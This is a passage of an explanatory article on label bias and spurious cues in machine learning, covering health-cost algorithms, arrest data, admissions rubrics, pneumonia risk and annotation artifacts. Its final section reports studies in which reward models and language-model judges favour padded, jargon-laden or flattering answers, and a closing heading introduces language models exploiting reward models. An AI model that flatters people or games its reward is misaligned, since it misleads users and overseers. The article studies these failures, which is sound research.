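| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label differed between the models, so it must account for the rise in the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for almost as much avoidable spending, which the programme can influence, as those whom the total-cost model ranked highest. A health system aiming only to prevent expensive emergencies would have done best with the avoidable-cost label, which also raised the Black share.

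The 14.1 per cent figure comes from a model trained on this hospital's patients. The commercial algorithm was trained on national data and gave a Black share of 17.7 per cent, so replacing it with the chronic-conditions model would have raised the share by about 9 percentage points, much less than the simulated rise to 46.5 per cent.

The hospital could have gained much of the benefit without replacing the algorithm. In another simulation, the researchers enrolled as many patients from each percentile of the commercial score as the hospital had, but chose those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile. Black patients made up 26.9 per cent of this group, compared with 19.2 per cent of the patients actually enrolled. The group had 6.4 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3 per cent among those actually enrolled. Ignoring the commercial score and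 enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health raised these figures only slightly, to 29.2 and 7.6 per cent. The simulations leave out practical constraints on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends.

To repair the model, the manufacturer kept its sample, inputs and training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined health with cost. The new label cut Black patients' excess of chronic conditions by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

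Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed, but only by changing the labels. They say new statistical techniques for fitting models, such as removing the correlation between the inputs and race, are "not required". Changing the labels takes a deep understanding of the field, the ability to find and extract the relevant data, and room to experiment. The researchers point out that private companies already invest heavily in better labels for predicting consumer behavior.

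### Patients' pain in place of a radiologist's grade

Better labels are often harder to find. According to National Academies slides on a knee arthritis study by Pierson and colleagues, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' own reports of their pain are much rarer.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

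Pierson and colleagues trained a network on 2,877 patients to predict reported pain from the X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, the average difference in pain between Black and other patients was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced this difference by 9 per cent, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43 per cent. The score also accounted for twice as much of the difference between income groups as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the difference between education groups.

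The network's only input was the X-ray, so its score should reflect causes of pain that are visible in the knee. But the network could instead have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. The researchers checked for this and found that the score predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group.

The improvement came partly from the new label and partly from including Black patients in the training data. When the researchers removed all Black patients, the score accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

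If surgeons used the score instead of the grade to decide whom to consider for a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. This result comes from a simulation, and the study did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. Reported pain is also a noisy label. The score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in reported pain, and the grade explained 10 per cent.

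### Two people with the same arrest record

Sometimes there is no better label to collect. The parole board's actuary, for example, cannot get a complete record of who reoffended, and arrests depend partly on where police work. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, cites research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study it cites measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

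Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input can make a model worse at predicting the intended target. Developers usually assume that more inputs can only help, because a model can learn to ignore a useless input, and this reasoning does hold for the recorded label. The paper's example is two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area.

Suppose, for example, that police make an arrest for half of all offences in the heavily policed area and a fifth of offences elsewhere. Two past arrests then suggest that the person in the heavily policed area committed about four offences and the other person about ten. Suppose also that people in both areas commit six offences on average, and that the number of offences a person commits in future tends to fall halfway between their past number and this average. The person in the heavily policed area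 will then commit about five offences and the other about eight, resulting in an average of 2.5 and 1.6 arrests respectively.

The person in the heavily policed area is therefore likely to be arrested more often despite committing fewer offences. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and location will rank the two correctly by arrests but in the wrong order by offending. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score, which at least does not reverse the order.

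### When an extra input makes predictions worse

The theorem in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* states when this happens. Let X be the inputs that the model will keep and Z the inputs that developers might remove. The best predictions of the label with and without Z are

Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y | X, Z] and Ŷ(X) = E[Y | X].

The difference between their mean squared errors, measured against the target Y\*, is

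E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y\*)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y\*)²] = V − 2C,

where

V = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] and C = E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y\* | X)].

V is how much Z reduces the squared error in predicting the label, so it is never negative. C is a covariance that is positive when, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions also tend to have higher values of the target.

If the label is the target, C equals V and the difference is −V, so adding Z helps as much as developers would expect. If C is zero or negative, adding Z makes predictions of the target worse, unless Z doesn't change them.

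The earlier cost example is a simple case. Let X be the number of chronic conditions and Z last year's bill, and suppose half the patients with five conditions come from each group. For these patients, a model that uses the bill predicts $5,000 in group 1 and $3,000 in group 2, while a model without it predicts $4,000 for everyone. If each condition counts as $1,000 of need, everyone's need is $5,000. In thousands of dollars, the squared errors with the bill are 0 for group 1 and 4 for group 2, which average 2. Without the bill, the squared error is 1 for everyone. The bill has no relation to need among these patients, so C is 0 and the difference of 1 equals V.

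A corollary gives a condition that is easier to apply. It covers a single input Z whose effect on the prediction is linear, so that Ŷ(X,Z) = f(X) + cZ. Removing Z improves the predictions of the target if Z changes them and either E[Cov(Y\*, Z | X)] = 0 or

sign(E[Cov(Y\*, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]).

In words, among people with the same other inputs, Z is either unrelated to the target or related to the label and the target in opposite directions. In the arrest example, people with the same record have more future arrests but commit fewer future offences where policing is heavier.

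Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary. Let d be the slope that relates Z to the target in the same way that c relates it to the label, so d = E[Cov(Y\*, Z | X)] / E[Var(Z | X)]. The theorem's formula then becomes

V − 2C = c(c − 2d) × E[Var(Z | X)].

If c is positive, removing Z therefore helps when c is more than twice d. An input that is relevant to the target can still do harm if the label exaggerates its importance more than twofold. This rule concerns squared error, so it makes sense only if the label and the target are on comparable scales.

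Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated population in which, during each of two periods,

behaviour = β × policing + other causes,

arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × behaviour + other causes.

Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and people's behaviour in the two periods is correlated. The task is to predict later arrests from earlier arrests, with or without the level of policing where the person lives as a second input. Including the level of policing always improves predictions of arrests, but it makes predictions of behaviour worse when β is small.

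With the paper's settings, the equations imply that policing is negatively related to future behaviour, given past arrests, only when β is below about 0.09. But under the twofold rule, leaving policing out is better until β reaches about 0.37. A modest real link between location and offending is therefore not enough to justify using location as an input in this population.

Removing inputs is a response to systematic errors in the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information helps if the label instead equals the target plus random noise unrelated to the inputs.

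### Arrest data and health data

For real arrest data, the decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests, and a second that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

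The records do not show who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person log-odds of offending equal to

−1 − (age / 100) + (past arrests / 2) + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The number ρ describes how offending differs between districts among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The model without location ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. No amount of arrest data can establish which is the case, because ρ concerns offending.

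Health data allow a more direct test because they contain a measure of need as well as cost. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs, using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The larger model had 150 inputs, covering demographics, current health and past costs. The smaller one kept only the 128 that describe current health.

They then counted how many high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic conditions in the following year, each model would enrol. Although both models were trained on the same cost label, the smaller one found more of these patients at every programme size and also enrolled more Black patients.

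The synthetic data only approximate the relationships in the real records, and the larger model used race as an input, which the commercial algorithm did not. The test therefore does not show exactly what would happen if the manufacturer removed past costs from its product. But the result fits with Rode and Leida, who found little racial disparity in cost models that do not use past costs.

Even without past costs as an input, a model trained on a cost label weighs each illness by how much it costs to treat. A patient with a disabling condition that is cheap to treat will get a low score. Replacing the cost label with one based on health could correct this, but removing inputs cannot.

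### Inputs that reveal a person's group

Past costs and neighbourhoods can do harm because they carry information about how labelling differs between groups. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, in datasets whose inputs revealed the group to different degrees.

The table shows the resulting gap between the groups, in percentage points. The gap is the difference in the share of truly positive people, according to the original labels, whom the model classifies as positive.

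| Prediction and group | AUC for guessing the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% switched | Gap with all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, by gender | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low community crime, by race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| High income, by gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin condition, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
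| Good credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The gap grew most where the inputs revealed the group almost perfectly, which fits Jones and Glocker's finding that wrong labels do more harm to a group that is easier to identify. In the last two rows, where the inputs revealed much less, even switching every positive label had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

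Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, the model also missed more of the truly positive people in the advantaged group, because it partly applied what it had learned from the wrong labels to everyone. Removing the inputs that reveal a group can therefore spread the errors more evenly without correcting them.

Ceccon and colleagues also removed inputs one at a time, starting with the one most strongly related to the group. In the income data, each removal weakened the effect of the switched labels on the gap between women and men. In the employment data, the switched labels had little effect even before any inputs were removed.

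A proposed summary of each dataset, called a *data bias profile*, is meant to help developers choose a repair. It covers how well the data represent each group, how well a model can separate positive from negative cases in each group, and how strongly the inputs reveal the group. In a trial on data with no switched labels, removing the single most revealing input greatly reduced the gap in predicted income between married and unmarried people but barely changed the gap in employment, as expected from the profiles. The trial had no separate measure of the intended target, so it shows that the groups' results became more similar, but not that the predictions became more correct.

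Removing people from the training data had a less certain effect. With 20 per cent of the positive labels switched, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. Most of those differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that adding people with biased labels can do more harm than good.

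### Choosing inputs with a rubric

Removing inputs that reveal a person's group is difficult when the input is text, because the clues may be spread throughout it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead start from a list of what the model should consider and leave out everything else.

The researchers studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions staff had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the target. To create a biased label, they added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest artificial advantage for men averaged 5 points.

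Models often receive text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. Isley and colleagues used about 1,000 numbers to represent each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts, along with a few structured facts. They left out the applicant's stated gender and trained a linear model to predict the biased scores.

To test the model for gender bias, they rewrote every application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and other clues, and compared the predictions. When the bias in the labels depends only on gender, the average difference between the two versions is

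difference = baseline + 2b × G.

The baseline is the difference for a model trained on the unbiased scores. G is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is male rises when the male version replaces the female one. G was 0.91, so the model reproduced about 91 per cent of the advantage the researchers had given men. At the highest level of bias, almost none of the 20 per cent of applicants ranked highest by the model were women, and the selected group's true scores had fallen.

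G was high because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Isley and colleagues considered three existing ways to reduce this:

- **Redaction** replaces names, pronouns and similar clues with neutral wording. A model could still guess gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 0.813.
- **Orthogonalisation** adjusts the embedding until none of its numbers correlates with gender. This pushes the model towards selecting equal shares of men and women, even if one group has better qualifications. It selected applicants with lower true scores than the rubric did.
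- **Marginalisation** averages the predictions for the male and female versions. This removes the difference between the versions by construction, but it selected substantially fewer women than the rubric did, and the selected group was weaker.

The researchers developed the rubric's 396 items with the admissions staff, covering topics such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item. Gender was much harder to predict from these scores, with an AUC of 0.617.

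A model trained to predict the biased label from the rubric scores alone showed almost no difference between the male and female versions. At every level of bias, it also selected the group that was most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. A model given both the rubric scores and the embeddings predicted the biased label better but the true scores worse, which is consistent with the theorem about extra inputs.

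The experiment favoured the rubric. The admissions staff helped to write it and their own scores served as the target, so it probably contained most of what determined those scores. It might do less well with a different target, such as success after graduation. When the researchers judged the selected groups by earlier grades and standardised test scores instead, the rubric was competitive but not always the best.

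The artificial bias was also unrelated to anything in the rubric. In another test, the researchers gave an advantage to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric still produced more balanced groups than the embeddings did, but the quality of the selected group fell as the advantage grew. Because an applicant's subject is a legitimate rubric item, the model could learn to give it too much weight, and removing irrelevant inputs could not prevent that.

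### What the data cannot settle

Deciding which inputs to remove requires a judgement about how they relate to the true target, which the data do not contain. Accuracy on held-out data, the usual check, is misleading here because it improves with any input that helps to predict the label. Checking that an input predicts the label equally well in different settings does not solve the problem either, since past costs may predict future costs at every hospital and still be a bad input for finding patients in need.

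Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small sample of people when measuring it for everyone would be too expensive. A sample too small for training may still be enough to compare models with different inputs. If even that is impossible, developers can simulate the target under a range of plausible assumptions, as the researchers did with ρ, and check whether the best choice of inputs stays the same. The researchers advise particular caution about inputs with no obvious direct relevance to the risk.

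A model trained on a better label still needs to be checked for spurious cues. In the two-hospital example, every label was correct and the marker still predicted pneumonia. If a manufacturer retrained a cost model on a health label, the new model could still rely on a feature of the training hospitals' records that happened to correlate with poor health there.

Pierson and colleagues tested their pain network for this problem by training it on patients from four of their five sites and testing it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, adjusting for the network's score reduced the racial difference in pain by 31 per cent at the new sites, compared with 7 per cent for the radiologist's grade. The reduction was 43 per cent when the training data included every site, but the network also had more patients to learn from in that case. Most of the improvement remained at new sites,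 which is good evidence that the network had learned something about knees and was not mainly recognising where an X-ray came from.

In the admissions study, a model used gender as a cue even though its labels were correct. When Isley and colleagues estimated the baseline in their formula, a model trained on the unbiased scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, with a margin of 0.56. The staff's scores showed no significant gender difference once the researchers adjusted for the rubric items. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender in their place. They raise the same possibility for a hiring tool at Amazon. The gender difference in the admissions model almost disappeared when they broadened the inputs to include more information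 about applicants' past academic performance. Changing the labels could not have achieved this, because the model was already trained on the labels the researchers had defined as correct.

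## Which cases contain both failures, or can be described as either?

The pneumonia classifier and the health algorithm are easy to sort because each has one main fault. Three other well-known cases are harder because the answer to the diagnostic question (would a model that perfectly predicted the recorded label still do the wrong thing?) depends on details that people often leave out when retelling them.

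### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11 per cent did.

A rule-learning program in the project found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules, but the team decided not to use the networks on patients.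 It knew how to correct the asthma problem but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

The explanation came from doctors, whom the researchers asked about the rule at a project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana. In the slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, they might keep part of their advantage if treated at home, though how much is unclear.

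Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 25 per cent die if they stay at home. A model trained at hospitals that send them all to intensive care predicts a 5 per cent risk of death. The table compares four uses of this model. In the last three, doctors want to know the risk of sending a patient home.

| Use of the model | Recorded death rate | Intended target | Failure |
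|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer forecasts deaths under the usual care | 5% | 5% | None |
| A hospital still sends all asthma patients to intensive care | 5% | 25% | Flawed label |
| A hospital treats all asthma patients at home | 25% | 25% | Spurious cue |
| A hospital treats a random half at home | 15% | 25% | Both |

In the last row, the two-term identity attributes 10 points of the 20-point error to the model's prediction of the label and 10 to the label itself. The first row matches Caruana's view in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the pneumonia model is good for health insurance but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

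If asthma is a spurious cue, the natural remedy is to edit the model. Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up separate risk scores for individual features and some pairs of features, each of which can be viewed as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to inspect. The model learned the same asthma pattern, but an expert could delete the asthma score or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana advises developers to leave suspect features in during training and edit their scores afterwards. If they removed asthma beforehand, the model could learn the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing, without anyone noticing.

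Deleting the asthma score, however, only stops the model from wrongly lowering the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It does not add any risk, and the hospital records do not show how much to add. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, so an expert would have to investigate each pattern separately.

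If the label is flawed, the remedy is to predict a different outcome. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, argue that fixing individual patterns leaves a deeper problem, because a model trained on the results of past treatment learns relationships that depend on how doctors chose that treatment. This problem resembles reliance on a spurious cue, but they address it by changing the target to the outcome a patient would have without treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) also connects the two descriptions, treating prediction under changed treatment patterns and prediction of risk without treatment as examples of the same kind of task.

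For decisions about admission, the flawed label is the more useful description. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that the project assumed a patient likely to survive in hospital would also be likely to survive at home. They also describe a "prediction paradox", in which acting on a prediction changes treatment and makes the prediction wrong. Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk of death below 10 per cent. If the model predicts 5 per cent for asthma patients, they go home and 25 per cent die. If developers retrain the model on those deaths, it predicts 25 per cent, so the hospital admits the patients to intensive care and 5 per cent die. Neither prediction matches the death rate that follows from using it. A model that predicts the risk of death at home doesn't have this problem, because that risk is 25 per cent whether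 or not the hospital admits the patients.

Learning this target requires data on patients who were treated at home. The model should predict E[Y⁰ | X], where Y⁰ is the outcome a patient would have if treated at home. One can estimate this from E[Y | X, T = 0], the average outcome among similar patients whom doctors treated at home (T = 0). *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) gives two conditions for this estimate. The inputs must include everything that influences both the treatment decision and the outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the baseline treatment, here treatment at home. The 1997 data fail the second condition because every patient was in hospital. A randomised trial could supply the missing outcomes, but Caruana's 2017 slides describe collecting the correct data for asthma as unethical.

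Some members of the team later used a dataset that included patients treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) also broadened the label from death to any "dire outcome", including severe complications and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. Of the 79 dire outcomes among the test patients, 57 per cent did not involve death. This label counts some patients whom intensive care saved, but it would still miss a patient who went to intensive care as a precaution and never had a crisis.

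The best model recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of those 394 had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The researchers had to assume that these 132 would have done equally well at home, the same assumption that failed for asthma patients. They argue that it is more plausible for patients with a very low predicted risk, and they call their results preliminary.

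The same problem affects newer models. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that its developers did not account for people starting statins during the study period. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people in the study started taking the drug.

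### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon abandoned an internal hiring tool that penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the tool's labels were flawed, because they came from past hiring decisions that were biased against women. But Isley and colleagues argue that a model could learn the same penalty from fair decisions if its inputs left out something relevant to the job.

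Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a job. Half of the men and 30 per cent of the women have a useful qualification, for which fair assessors add one point. The model's inputs omit this qualification. Fifty of the women mention a women's club on their résumés, and 30 per cent of these fifty have the qualification, the same share as among the other women.

Of the 50 résumés with the word "women's", 15 (30 per cent) belong to qualified applicants, compared with 445 (about 47 per cent) of the other 950. If the applicants are otherwise alike, the best prediction is 0.17 points lower for résumés with the word, even though no assessor objected to the word. Adding the qualification to the inputs would remove the penalty. If the qualification had been more common among women, the word would have raised the predicted score.

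Isley and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. In the test they used on their admissions models, the average difference between the predictions for the male and female versions of an application is

difference = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ,

where sⱼ is how much input j changes on average when the male version replaces the female one, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives that input. Fair labels do not guarantee that the sum is zero. An input that changes with gender can receive weight because it helps to predict a missing qualification.

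Their admissions study suggests that this can happen with real applications, since fuller inputs almost removed a model's preference for the female versions. But they present no data from Amazon, so their argument shows only that another explanation is possible besides the usual one.

If Amazon's past decisions were biased, a perfect predictor of them would also be biased, so the label is at fault. If the decisions were fair, a perfect predictor would treat equally qualified men and women alike, so the fault would lie in how the model used its inputs. This fault would still differ from the pneumonia classifier's reliance on the hospital. The word "women's" would still predict fair scores among new applicants from the same population, so neither held-out data nor a comparison of average scores would reveal a problem. Qualified women would be harmed because their scores would be too low. The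 word is a spurious cue if "spurious" means irrelevant to the job, but if it means unstable, the word is spurious only where the link changes between gender and the qualification missing from the model's inputs.

Several kinds of data could help to decide between the explanations:

- **Fuller inputs.** Amazon could add the missing job-relevant information and retrain the model. If the penalty disappeared while the labels stayed the same, missing information would be the likely cause. If it remained, the labels might be biased or the inputs might still be incomplete.
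- **A test of the assessors.** Researchers could give the people who made the hiring decisions otherwise identical résumés with and without the word "women's". Isley and colleagues describe a well-known experiment of this type, in which employers responded less often to applications with names that suggested a Black applicant. A lower rating for the word would be direct evidence of a biased label, provided the assessors still judged résumés as they had when the training data were collected.
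- **A separate measure of ability.** Job performance could serve as one, but employers observe it only for the people they hire. New assessors could instead rate a sample of past applicants without knowing their gender.

Both explanations could be true. Better inputs would then remove only part of the penalty, and so would fairer labels.

### Telltale words in language datasets

People who label data usually receive an input and choose a label for it. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, paid workers instead wrote sentences to fit given labels. They read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Because the workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, their writing habits could reveal the label.

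In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It chose the right label for 67 per cent of the SNLI test pairs, whereas always choosing the most common label would be right for 34 per cent. On MNLI, its accuracy was about 53 per cent.

Words such as "nobody" and "no" were signs of a contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many of the captions described dogs. Workers often wrote a true sentence by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal", and one that might be true by adding a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick".

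The patterns also affected stronger models, which were given both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues tested three, and the best was right on 93.4 per cent of the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier had got right, but on only 72.7 per cent of those it had got wrong. The telltale words might not explain the whole gap, because the pairs the simple classifier got wrong may also be harder.

Gururangan and colleagues write that the artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect", so the labels were not the problem. A model that predicted every label correctly, including for sentences written by people with different writing habits, would do what the designers wanted. The failure is therefore reliance on a spurious cue, even though the labelling process created the cue.

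Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue to those classes. They would also lose useful examples, such as pairs from which a model can learn that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the patterns across the labels instead.

Individual workers have their own habits too. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested a language model on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent. They then held five groups of five OpenBookQA writers out of training and tested the model on those writers' questions. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random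 splits of the same size.

In both multiple-choice datasets, harder questions were not the main reason that accuracy was lower on unseen writers. Geva and colleagues held out the most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of each writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on each writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy on MNLI changed little, perhaps because it had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test data.

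These results do not fully separate writing habits from labelling standards. If one worker had a looser idea of what counts as a contradiction, some labels would be wrong, and the worker's identity would help a model predict the label even without any difference in writing habits. A second group of workers could check for this by relabelling a sample of the pairs.

When people judge existing text, their habits can directly affect the labels. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, some annotators were biased against African American English when they marked posts as offensive. A model that matched their labels perfectly would have repeated the bias.

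Later studies have found similar clues in many datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues, in which models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Mirage* found in 2026 that leading models could answer many questions about images they had not been given.

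Researchers have also begun to automate the search for such cues. After finding cues that BERT and RoBERTa relied on, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the models on examples balanced across those cues and the labels. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test for detecting models that classify sentence pairs by the words they share. They also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a dataset for testing reward models, but they did not test whether any model relied on those patterns.

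### How one failure can lead to the other

A cue that a model learns from flawed labels at one organisation can be spurious at another. Suppose a company's assessors unfairly mark down résumés that mention women's clubs, and a model learns to do the same. At that company, the model predicts the recorded ratings well, and the fault is in the label. If a second company with fair assessors uses the model, mentions of women's clubs no longer predict lower ratings, so the model makes errors even when judged by the recorded ratings. Testing the same model against each company's ratings would therefore reveal a problem at the second company that it would miss at the first.

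Developers therefore need to state what they want to predict, and where and how people will use the model, before they look for the fault. For medical models, van Geloven and colleagues propose adding this statement to existing reporting guidelines. Developers would describe the exact risk a model estimates, including whether it is the risk for a patient who is already being treated, starts treatment later or goes without it.

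## Which failure occurs when language models are trained on human feedback?

To train a reward model, developers usually show human raters two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. A language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the recorded label Y is the rater's choice, and the intended target Y\* is the answer that is actually better.

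Most reward models give each answer a score r and convert a pair of scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

Pr[rater prefers answer 1] = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.

If raters prefer flattering or padded answers, the label is flawed. If the reward model ranks longer answers higher more often than the raters do, it has learned a spurious cue. Researchers can tell which has happened by comparing how raters and the reward model rank the same pairs of answers, with each pair differing in only one feature.

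### Length, flattery and three other features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would tend to affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

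The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for the raters. The gap was similar for jargon, at 47.5 per cent compared with 20.9 per cent. But the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than the raters, who chose it about half the time.

The two-term identity from earlier can divide up these errors. Let f be the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the longer answer, m the share in which raters do, and t the share in which the longer answer really is better. If padding never improves an answer, t is 0 and the error for length is

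0.601 − 0 = (0.601 − 0.337) + (0.337 − 0).

About 26 of the 60 points come from the reward models' exaggeration and 34 from the raters' own taste. The 34 is an upper limit because it assumes that the longer versions contained no useful extra information, and some may have. For flattery, the same assumption attributes the whole error to the raters' taste.

The reward models and raters often disagreed about individual pairs, which these averages do not show. In the flattery test, both chose the flattering version at about the same rate, but the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 40.6 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would have produced a different choice in 50 per cent, since the raters chose the flattering version about half the time. The raters also often disagreed with each other. Their reported agreement rate implies that all three chose the same answer in fewer than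 a quarter of the flattery pairs, excluding those with ties or no majority.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which can add a second error to the first. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the same pairs, the models chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

The reward models' training data may partly explain their excesses. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. For lists, it was 65.5 per cent. Jargon may often accompany expertise, so the labels could be right and jargon would still help to predict them. But the people who judged the test pairs had not labelled the training data. If the original labellers liked jargon more than the test raters did, part of the gap comes from flawed training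 labels. Having the test raters relabel a sample of the training pairs would help to show whether this is so.

As a remedy, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the rejected answer, the text equivalent of adding watermarks to random photographs. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs.

The average difference between the models' and raters' preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and disagreement on individual pairs fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, which the models had preferred more often than the raters had. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, still above the raters' 33.7 per cent.

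For flattery, the reward models' disagreement with the raters rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent after the repair, a change small enough to be due to chance. Even a real increase might not mean the models got worse. They already favoured flattery less than the raters did, so a repair that makes them favour it even less moves them away from the label and perhaps towards the target. The study did not measure which answers were truly better, so it cannot show whether the repair helped or harmed the models.

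### When a language model exploits the reward model

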